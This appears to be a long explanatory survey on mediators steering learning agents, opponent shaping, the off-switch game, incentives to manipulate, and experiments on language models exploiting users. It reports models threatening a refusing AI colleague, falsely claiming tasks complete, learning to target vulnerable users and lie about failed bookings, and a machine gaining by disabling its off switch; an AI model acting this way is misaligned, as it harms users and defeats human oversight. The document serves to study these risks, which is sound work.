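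If the software always chose the better road, the city could find the figure to within about 3p by binary search in five trips. But a no-regret learner can make many mistakes when the payment is close to the indifference point, because it loses so little by each one. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator therefore tests two payments at each step, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the remaining range, and repeats each many times. It draws a conclusion only if the player takes the paid option in at least 75% of rounds or at most 25%. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one must produce a clear result.

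The table shows how the search might begin if the software's regret after N trips is at most √N pounds.

| Range still possible | Payments tested | Trips at each payment | Road used at lower payment | Road used at higher payment | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100p | 25p and 75p | 256 | Mostly high street | Mostly ring road | 17–83p |
| 17–83p | 33p and 67p | 576 | Mixed | Mostly ring road | 17–72p |
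| 17–72p | 31p and 58p | 830 | Mostly high street | Mostly ring road | 26–63p |

At a payment of 33p, the high street is better by less than 2p a trip. The software's regret can be as high as £24, so it could use the ring road on all 576 trips, which would lose less than £10. The city therefore can't conclude anything from a mixture of roads. At 67p, the wrong road costs the company about 32p a trip, so the software can choose it at most 75 times.

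In the worst case, the city would need about 570,000 trips to narrow the range to 5p. A real learning algorithm might need far fewer, but the city can't count on that if it assumes so little about the software. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number needed, and earlier work proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

The city learns only how much more the company values one road than the other, because the company would make the same choices if both roads became 20p more valuable to it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), which introduced this way of learning from no-regret players, has the same limitation. This doesn't matter for steering, because only the differences in value affect what a player does.

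### Several players at once

With several players, one player's preferences may depend on what the others do. The mediator therefore studies one player at a time and pays the others enough to keep them on fixed actions. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a payment of 2 makes the chosen action better than any alternative. The others still sometimes choose different actions while they learn, so each test has to last longer.

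The mediator has to repeat this for every combination of actions, and ten players with two options each have 1,024 combinations. Yorulmaz and Başar show that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of combinations times the cube of the number of players, which is about a million here. The corresponding figure for the 2025 method is about 10¹⁷. These figures leave out constants and the required precision, so they show how the number of rounds grows, not how many a mediator would need.

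Games with several turns are harder because the mediator sees only the path the players took, and some situations rarely come up. If a situation comes up in one round in ten, the method may need a hundred times as many rounds to learn about it. Yorulmaz and Başar prove a lower bound on the number of rounds that rises only tenfold, so a better method may exist.

### From learning to steering

Once the mediator has estimated the payoffs, it looks for a plan that serves its goal and that no player would gain by disobeying. When a player's turn comes, the mediator privately tells that player what to do. Game theorists call such a plan an extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

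The probing car learns and steers with the same movement, but this mediator alternates between the two. In a game of a million rounds, it uses 31,622 for learning and the rest for steering. It starts steering while its estimates are still imprecise and improves its recommendations as the estimates become more precise.

During steering, the mediator pays every player a small bonus if all of them obey. If only some obey, it pays them a large sum and the others nothing. With two players and a million rounds, the bonus is 0.18 and the large sum is 90, in a game where no outcome is worth more than 1. The promise of 90 removes the risk of being the only one to obey, and the mediator no longer has to pay it once both players obey.

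Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the players' departures from the plan, the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium, and the average payment all shrink towards zero as the game goes on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proven upper bounds on departures and shortfall halve when the game is 16 times as long. The bound on the average payment halves only when the game is 256 times as long, and the mediator's total spending may keep growing.

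They tested the method in 20 runs of the game Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0.6 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag gets nothing and the other gets 0.7. The players soon followed the mediator's recommendations, but the recommendations took longer to settle on the stag. This was an easy test, because neither hunter gains by leaving the stag once both are hunting it. In ten runs of a simple form of poker, all three measures also fell over the course of 50,000 steering rounds, after some early fluctuation.

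### Payments that can't fade

The payments can fade only because the mediator is steering towards an equilibrium. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator who may want an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Two players repeatedly decide whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows the conditions and can send both players a signal about them.

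Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. If both players invest, each gains 2 in good conditions and loses 3 in bad ones. A player who invests alone gains 1, and one who doesn't invest gets nothing. The mediator wants both to invest every time, but each would then lose an average of 0.5 a round. It can make them more willing to invest after one signal only by making them less willing after the other. So it has to pay each player an average of at least 0.5 a round for as long as it wants both to invest.

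Advice can still speed up learning. If the mediator announces before the game how its signals will depend on the conditions, the players can start closer to the outcome it wants, and Yorulmaz and colleagues show that this makes learning faster by a constant factor. But the mediator in this game already knows the players' payoffs, so it learns nothing new about them from the players' responses.

A player who knows another player's payoffs may need to reveal very little to steer them. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, a manipulator steers a cautious opponent by truthfully revealing some of its own future moves. If each player makes ten choices between two options, the game has over a million possible endings. The manipulator can bring about any ending that such disclosures could produce, and it needs to reveal at most ten moves to do so. It has to know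 the opponent's payoffs to choose which moves to reveal.

### Threatening to withhold information

A player who gives useful advice can also threaten to stop. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers a principal that knows something about current conditions and advises an agent over many steps. For example, a navigation app may want to spread traffic across the city, while the driver it advises only wants to get home.

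In the example, the principal gets nothing if it stays silent. If it reveals everything to an agent who thinks only about the current step, the agent takes the route the principal wants, which is worth 6 to the principal. Given the same information, a far-sighted agent keeps returning to the place where the information is most useful, and the principal gets only 4/3. But if the principal threatens to withhold all future information after any disobedience, the far-sighted agent also takes the route worth 6.

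Gan and colleagues prove that a principal who uses such a threat against a far-sighted agent always does as well as one who gives the best advice to an agent expecting no further advice. The threat is also easy to compute, whereas finding even an approximately optimal strategy without threats can be intractable. Both sides know all the payoffs, so the principal learns nothing new from the agent's obedience.

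*Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (Tang and Subramanian, 2024) describes a two-stage game in which a principal threatens to withhold information from a receiver. In each stage, the receiver has to match its action to a hidden state, and both sides lose 1,000 if it fails. Two actions match each state. In the first stage, one gives the receiver 500 and the principal 1, and the other gives the receiver 1 and the principal 1.01. In the second stage, either matching action gives each of them about 1. The principal reveals the state in the first stage and threatens to keep quiet in the second unless the receiver chooses the action that gives the principal 1.01. Carrying out the threat would be absurd, because the receiver might then fail to match the state and both would lose 1,000.

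The receiver loses 499 by complying. But if it had to guess in the second stage, it would lose about 499.5 on average instead of gaining about 1. The information is worth about 500.5 to the receiver, so it complies, and the principal gains 0.01. If the receiver defied the threat, carrying it out would leave the principal 500.5 worse off on average, because wrong guesses hurt the principal too. The threat is therefore credible only if the principal can commit to it in advance. Tang and Subramanian consider this an abuse of commitment and study games in which the principal can commit only one stage at a time.

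If the principal did not know how much the receiver valued the information, the receiver's answer would be evidence of that value. Compliance would show that the information was worth at least 499 to the receiver. The principal would learn the value more precisely by varying its demand, as the city varied its payment.

### Shaping how another program learns

The mediator influences players by changing what they earn, but a program can also influence another player by changing what that player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. An ordinary learning program adjusts its strategy as if the other player's strategy were fixed. LOLA instead calculates how its own change will affect the other player's next update.

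If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' strategies and V₁ is the first player's payoff, an ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). As *LOQA* (2024) explains, LOLA tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other player's next learning step. The calculation works because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁.

Suppose program B does program A a favour with probability y, and A returns each favour with probability x. Each favour adds 3 to A's payoff and subtracts 1 from B's. Each returned favour adds 2 to B's payoff and subtracts 1 from A's. A's average payoff is therefore y(3 − x), and B's is y(2x − 1). At the start, x is 0.5 and y is 0.2.

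If A treats y as fixed, raising x by a small amount d lowers its payoff by 0.2d, so it returns fewer favours. But a higher x also gives B a reason to do more favours. If B's learning rate is 0.1, its next update raises y by 0.2d more than it otherwise would, which adds 0.5d to A's payoff. The net gain is 0.3d, so a LOLA learner returns more favours. If B's learning rate were below 0.04, the gain would be smaller than the loss. A therefore has to know how B learns as well as what B's payoffs are.

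The standard test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Ordinary learners end up defecting, but two LOLA learners usually arrive at tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it requires the other player's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates, and looks only one update ahead. A later method, M-FOS, treats the other player's whole course of learning as one long game. It tries different behaviour and observes how the other player's updates change, so it can learn to shape that player without being given their learning rule.

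A 2025 method called Advantage Alignment replaces the look-ahead with a simpler adjustment. It uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is for a player than that player's average at that point. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, in which the program adds to its own advantage the product of the other player's advantage, the program's past advantages and a chosen weight.

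Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the program and 2 for the other player, and the weight is 0.5. If the program's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so the program becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, so it becomes less likely to cooperate. The result resembles tit-for-tat, but the method also works with more than two players and when players see only part of the situation.

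### A player who knows about the learning

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. If both players use LOLA, this assumption is false, and each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" and notes that it can lead LOLA players away from stable outcomes. Its method tries to correct the inconsistency by accounting for the other player's shaping.

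A more serious problem is that players who look ahead may hide their preferences, as the soft target did in the two-stage threat game. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) points out that many encouraging results about learning from interaction assume that only one player plans ahead. It finds that when both do, a player who doesn't know the other's preferences generally can't learn enough from interaction alone to earn as much as she could if she knew them.

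The owner of a learning program can mislead a mediator without changing the program. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who let no-regret programs play for them and find that these users generally have an incentive to misstate their preferences to their own programs.

For example, the delivery company could tell its software that the high street is worth 70p more per trip, not 35p. The software would then respond to the city's tests as a company with that preference would, and the city would conclude that it had to pay 70p. If the city tested 500 trips at 50p, the company would lose 15p on each by staying on the high street, or £75 in all. It would then gain an extra 35p on every paid trip and recover the £75 after 215 trips.

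Yorulmaz and Başar's guarantee doesn't cover this case. Measured by the company's true preferences, the software's regret would grow by 15p on each of those 500 trips, and a no-regret learner's regret can't keep growing at that rate. Their method also assumes that players treat each labelled test as a separate learning problem, but a company that plans ahead would see that its answer to one test affects the payments it is offered later. They suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

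### A manager and a subordinate that always refuses

A target's response is informative only if it can vary. In 2026 the organisation Compassion in Machine Learning tested what language models do when a colleague refuses to cooperate. In its Manager Coercion Bench, a model works at an analytics company and needs another AI worker, Atlas, to complete a simple task, such as tidying a data file. Only Atlas can do the task, and according to the instructions, Atlas will be decommissioned if it fails. Atlas politely declines every time.

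The model can send Atlas another message, report that the task is complete or report that it has failed. Each message gets a pressure rating on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The models received no instruction to apply pressure. Each model attempted each of ten tasks three times in each version of the test, with at most 12 turns per conversation.

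The six models were Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the default version, where the model was Atlas's peer and rated its own messages, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations (74%). The two Claude models generally did no more than rephrase the task, though they made one threat in a later repeat of the test. Atlas was normally Claude Haiku 4.5, so usually only the Claude models were dealing with a model from their own developer.

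Authority made threats more common. When the researchers hid the scale, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 109 of 240 conversations (45%) as peers and 166 of 240 (69%) as managers. A reader suggested that some of these messages might be helpful warnings, since the instructions said Atlas would be decommissioned. One of the researchers replied that models still made such threats when the instructions left this out, though some did so a little less often.

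Only Grok and Gemini falsely reported that the task was complete. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure. When given the option to report failure, Gemini made a false report in one of 30 conversations and Grok made none, but this option did not stop the threats.

A manager could have learnt from Atlas's refusals that pressure was not working. Suppose it first thought there was an even chance that Atlas was a worker that gives in to pressure, and expected each message to succeed with such a worker 30% of the time. After five refusals, the chance that Atlas was such a worker would have fallen to 14%, and after 11 to 2%. This would have been a good reason to report failure. But no threat could have revealed Atlas's breaking point, because Atlas didn't have one. A manager that already knew Atlas refused everyone would have learnt nothing from another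 refusal.

The researchers, by contrast, could learn about the managers, because Atlas's refusal gave each manager the same choice between threatening, lying and admitting failure. Some models may have realised that they were being tested. DeepSeek was the only one whose full reasoning the researchers could read, and in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager it recognised that it might be in a test. It did not behave better in those conversations and still tended to threaten Atlas's existence.

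## AI systems that learn from the people they influence

Suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to the person it works for. She knows which, but the machine does not. If it goes ahead without asking, she loses 1 on average. If it shuts itself down, she gets 0. If it describes the plan and waits, she will approve a good plan and switch the machine off to stop a bad one, so she gets 5 on average.

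Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this choice in general in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, shut down, or wait while she decides whether to press its off switch. They prove that if she always chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information about the plan's value, and free information can't hurt a decision-maker when nobody else has conflicting aims.

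This works only if her answer depends on whether the plan is good. Suppose the machine can word its request so persuasively that she always says yes. Her answer then carries zero bits of information instead of one, and the plan goes ahead whether it is good or bad, so the plan's average value to her falls back to −1. The table also gives the average reward of a different machine, which earns 1 point for each yes and nothing otherwise.

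| What the machine does | Chance that she says yes | Average value to her | Average reward for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | Not asked | −1 | 0 |
| Shuts itself down | Not asked | 0 | 0 |
| Asks and waits | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Persuades her to say yes | 100% | −1 | 1 |

A machine that shares her goal has no reason to persuade her in this way, because it would lose 6 points, but persuasion doubles the reward of the machine that earns points for approval. A machine whose reward was her payoff plus a bonus for each yes would gain from persuasion once the bonus exceeded 12.

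### When the human makes mistakes

Even a machine that shares the human's goal may have a reason to overrule her if she sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose she errs with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking her is worth 5 − 11e, which is still better than shutting down unless she errs more than 45% of the time. But if the machine were 90% sure that the plan was good, acting at once would be worth 7.8 and asking would be worth 9 − 10.2e, so it would do better to act without asking if she erred more than 12% of the time. It could achieve the same result by disabling the off switch or persuading her to say yes.

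Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which her chance of saying yes rises with the plan's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, like a bolt of lightning hitting the power supply. The first is larger when the robot is more uncertain and her answers depend more closely on the plan's value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear task and an unreliable passenger, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

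Designers could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain, but it would then be less useful. In the model, the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. Suppose the robot whose plan has an even chance of being good could find out for certain whether it is by reading the human's files. If she errs 5% of the time, asking her is worth 4.45, while disabling the switch, reading the files and acting only on a good plan is worth 5.

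### Incentives to observe and incentives to change

Influence diagrams, which show what each decision and payoff depends on, can help designers find such incentives before they build a system. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an incentive to observe a variable from an incentive to change it. Its example is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fitter. The best answer depends on how active the user is, which the program can't measure, so it relies on the step count from the user's fitness tracker.

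A program has an observation incentive for a variable if seeing that variable before choosing an action could improve its expected performance. This program has an observation incentive for her physical activity, and for the step count as a substitute. It has none for an estimate of her walking distance calculated from the step count, because the estimate adds no information to the count.

The program has an intervention incentive if it could expect to do better by changing how a variable's value is determined. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive can arise for two reasons. One is control, since getting the user to be more active would make her fitter. The other is better information. Updating the tracker's software would not in itself make her fitter, but it would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. A single intervention can serve both purposes.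 If the program persuaded her to wear the tracker all day, it would get a more accurate count, and she might also walk more because she knew the tracker was counting her steps.

Some variables are worth observing but not changing, and others are the reverse. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them wouldn't make anyone fitter. If the program already knows how the tracker works, finding out how skilful its designer was would teach it nothing more, but a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker.

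An agent can have an intervention incentive for a variable it can't change. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, therefore define a narrower instrumental control incentive, which covers only variables that an agent can influence and has a reason to influence. In their example, Mr Jones wants green grass and decides whether to run his sprinkler. He has an instrumental control incentive for the grass but not for the weather, because he would gain by controlling the weather but his decision doesn't affect it. On a diagram, the variable must either lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its payoff or be the payoff itself.

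In the off-switch example, the human's answer lies on such a path, because how the machine asks affects her answer, and her answer affects its payoff. This is true whether the machine shares her goal or earns points for approval, so the diagram shows that the machine may have a reason to influence her answer, but not whether it gains from an honest answer or from a yes.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

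A machine that learns its goal from people can have a reason to steer them towards a goal that is easy to achieve. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) attributes this to a conflict between following present values and learning future ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while medicine is worth 1.

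| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother favours banking and the father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last case, the child knows both answers beforehand, so the child learns nothing by asking and is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask. This can be wasteful even by the child's own standards. If asking the mother reduced the reward from either career by 1, the child would still ask her, because banking would be worth 9 and medicine only 1. But a child already committed to either career would rather ask the father, to avoid losing that 1.

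A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule and get the reward if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program can expect more reward if it reverses the rule.

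In an uninfluenceable process, the correct goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so the agent can learn the goal but cannot change it. For example, if a child's parents agree on an answer, the child can learn it by asking either one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Human preferences may not be fixed, because a system can change them, just as a nudge from a self-driving car can make a distracted driver alert. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he gives a rating of −100 when the system first shows him conspiracy material. Once he has changed, he likes the material and rates each further showing 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings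 Bob gives at each step, its best policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him the material.

Using Bob's initial preferences instead would prevent this conversion. But if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. We also can't tell from the mathematics whether his initial or later preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. They could describe a teacher getting a reluctant pupil to enjoy reading, for example.

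### Explanation and manipulation

In the forum post *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong considers whether a machine could learn people's values without manipulating them. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation without relying on human values. A helpful adviser who knows more than her listener has to simplify, leave things out and choose what to emphasise, as a manipulator does. Requiring truthfulness isn't enough, because someone can mislead by choosing which truths to tell first. The adviser seems to differ from the manipulator only in leaving the listener with a better understanding of the situation. But a machine rewarded for improving the listener's understanding has an incentive to produce a particular state of mind in the listener, which is close to manipulation.

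One commenter showed that better understanding may not be enough, because someone can learn only true things and still make a worse choice. Suppose she believes that one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both, but she plays the second, which is the better one. An informer then shows her many real results from the second machine, and her estimate for it falls to 2/3. She switches to the first machine, which she still believes pays 1, and earns 1/6 less per play on average. If the informer did this on purpose, the commenter would call it manipulation.

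Other commenters were more hopeful. One observed that teachers measure understanding well enough, and suggested defining a good explanation instead of listing every form of manipulation. Another thought Armstrong had shown only that simple definitions fail. Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, so banning particular practices could help. He also expects a machine with values close to ours to have less reason to manipulate us.

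### Training on simulated users

Companies can train a chatbot on ratings from its users, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Each rating is then both evidence of what the user wants and what the chatbot learns to obtain. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this could lead to.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. The scenarios covered personal problems, failed bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

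When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to act on harmful desires such as drug use. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned one.

More worryingly, when only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of other users implied independence. The model still treated the two groups differently when the susceptible users were not described as gullible, so it could use other cues.

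A simplified calculation shows why a model would learn to target so few people. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible approve only of harmful replies, and everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that always gives good replies gets approval 98% of the time, and one that always gives harmful replies gets it 2% of the time. Only a model that tells the two types of user apart can reach 100%. During training, random variation in the model's replies works like probing, because the ratings reveal which kind of reply each type rewards. Afterwards, the model can recognise a user's type from the conversation and doesn't need to probe.

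A model that learns enough about each user to serve them well can also learn which users to exploit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants, but concedes that such a system could use a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities to persuade them, or gradually change their preferences to suit its own aims.

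Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. More than a third of random samples of 50 conversations would contain no susceptible user. In the experiment, the targeted model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Its written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the harm either, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

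Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed in safety training data, but the model still learned harmful behaviour even when that data made up 75% of the total. The extra data improved its scores on standard tests, so it seemed safer than it was. They then used another model to remove problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking.

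The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often such results occur in practice. No real person gave a rating, and Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in the scenarios about risky choices was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also from 2024.

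Users can exploit the same feedback loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone else.

### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models would exploit vulnerable people if a company gave the models a reason to. The study put the company's goal in the models' instructions instead of training them on feedback, so it does not show whether newer models would learn to target people as Williams's models did.

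In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, the model cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

Jiang and colleagues built 540 such scenarios and collected 619,600 replies. They first found which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that promoted this other option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The share reached 69.3% when the instructions also offered the model 100 points for success and asked it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

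To test whether the models were exploiting vulnerability, the researchers paired each message with a control that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then measured how much more often the models used the customer's situation as a sales argument when given a sales goal, and compared that increase between the two versions. The models exploited some vulnerabilities but not others. The increase was 10.4 percentage points greater for customers short of money than for their controls, and 6.7 points greater for those in distress. It was 3.4 points smaller for people who said they didn't understand such things, and no different for people with nobody to consult.

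Newer models varied widely in how often they promoted the hidden goal. Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies under the basic instruction, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% under any instruction. Of the 15 models, 14 followed the goal and 12 used distress or financial strain to support it. No real customers took part, so these figures measure attempts at manipulation, not whether they would have worked.

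*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. They also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

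### Proposed remedies

One way to remove the incentive to manipulate is to ensure that the answers people read never affect the system's reward. In Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", which Everitt and colleagues describe, a system answers a question, and a coin toss then decides whether people read the answer. The system gets a reward only if nobody reads the answer and it later proves correct. It therefore can't get a reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as predicting a bankruptcy that happens because investors believe the prediction. But it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, and that prediction may be wrong once people do. The method is also hard to apply to personal advice, because nobody can find out whether advice helped someone who never saw it.

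Armstrong and colleagues propose a related method in which the agent adopts the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, so nothing it does now can change that goal. But its designers have to choose a suitable default, and the agent has to work out what people would have told it under that policy. A simpler alternative is Armstrong's "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing by ending up with one set of values instead of another. It has no reason to manipulate the people teaching it, but it also has no reason to make sure it learns the right values.

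Designers could also make a system optimize only for the near future, so that it gains nothing from changing someone's preferences slowly. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps only partly, because shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Experiments by Williams and colleagues support this, since their models learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two exchanges.

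Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of defining good behaviour when preferences can change. Some reward undesirable influence, and the rest are so restrictive that in many situations the best policy is to do nothing. One definition rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, but people seldom agree on which influence qualifies.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later forum post, reviews other attempts to separate good advice from manipulation. One would penalise a machine for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the machine had done nothing. But learning a simple fact can change a person's aims, so the penalty would also discourage the machine from giving useful information. Another would make the machine indifferent to what people conclude. This would remove its reason to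 steer them, but the post argues that nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it.

A third approach is to have machines learn which kinds of influence people approve of, without trying to define manipulation. The post objects that a machine could gradually change the standards by which people judge it. This problem seems less serious for a chatbot with fixed training than for a system that keeps learning from the people it talks to, because the chatbot can't adapt to the standards it has changed.

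If prevention fails, outsiders could look for manipulation in the conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative sales pitches with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models averaged at most 62% without special training. Half of the test replies were exploitative, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If one reply in 20 were exploitative and a detector were 79% accurate on both exploitative and non-exploitative replies, only about one in six flagged replies would be exploitative.

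The detectors were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. They were also poor at detecting whether a company had ordered a sales pitch when the company's instructions told the model to hide the goal. Given one pitch that a company had ordered and one it had not, a detector would rank them correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%.
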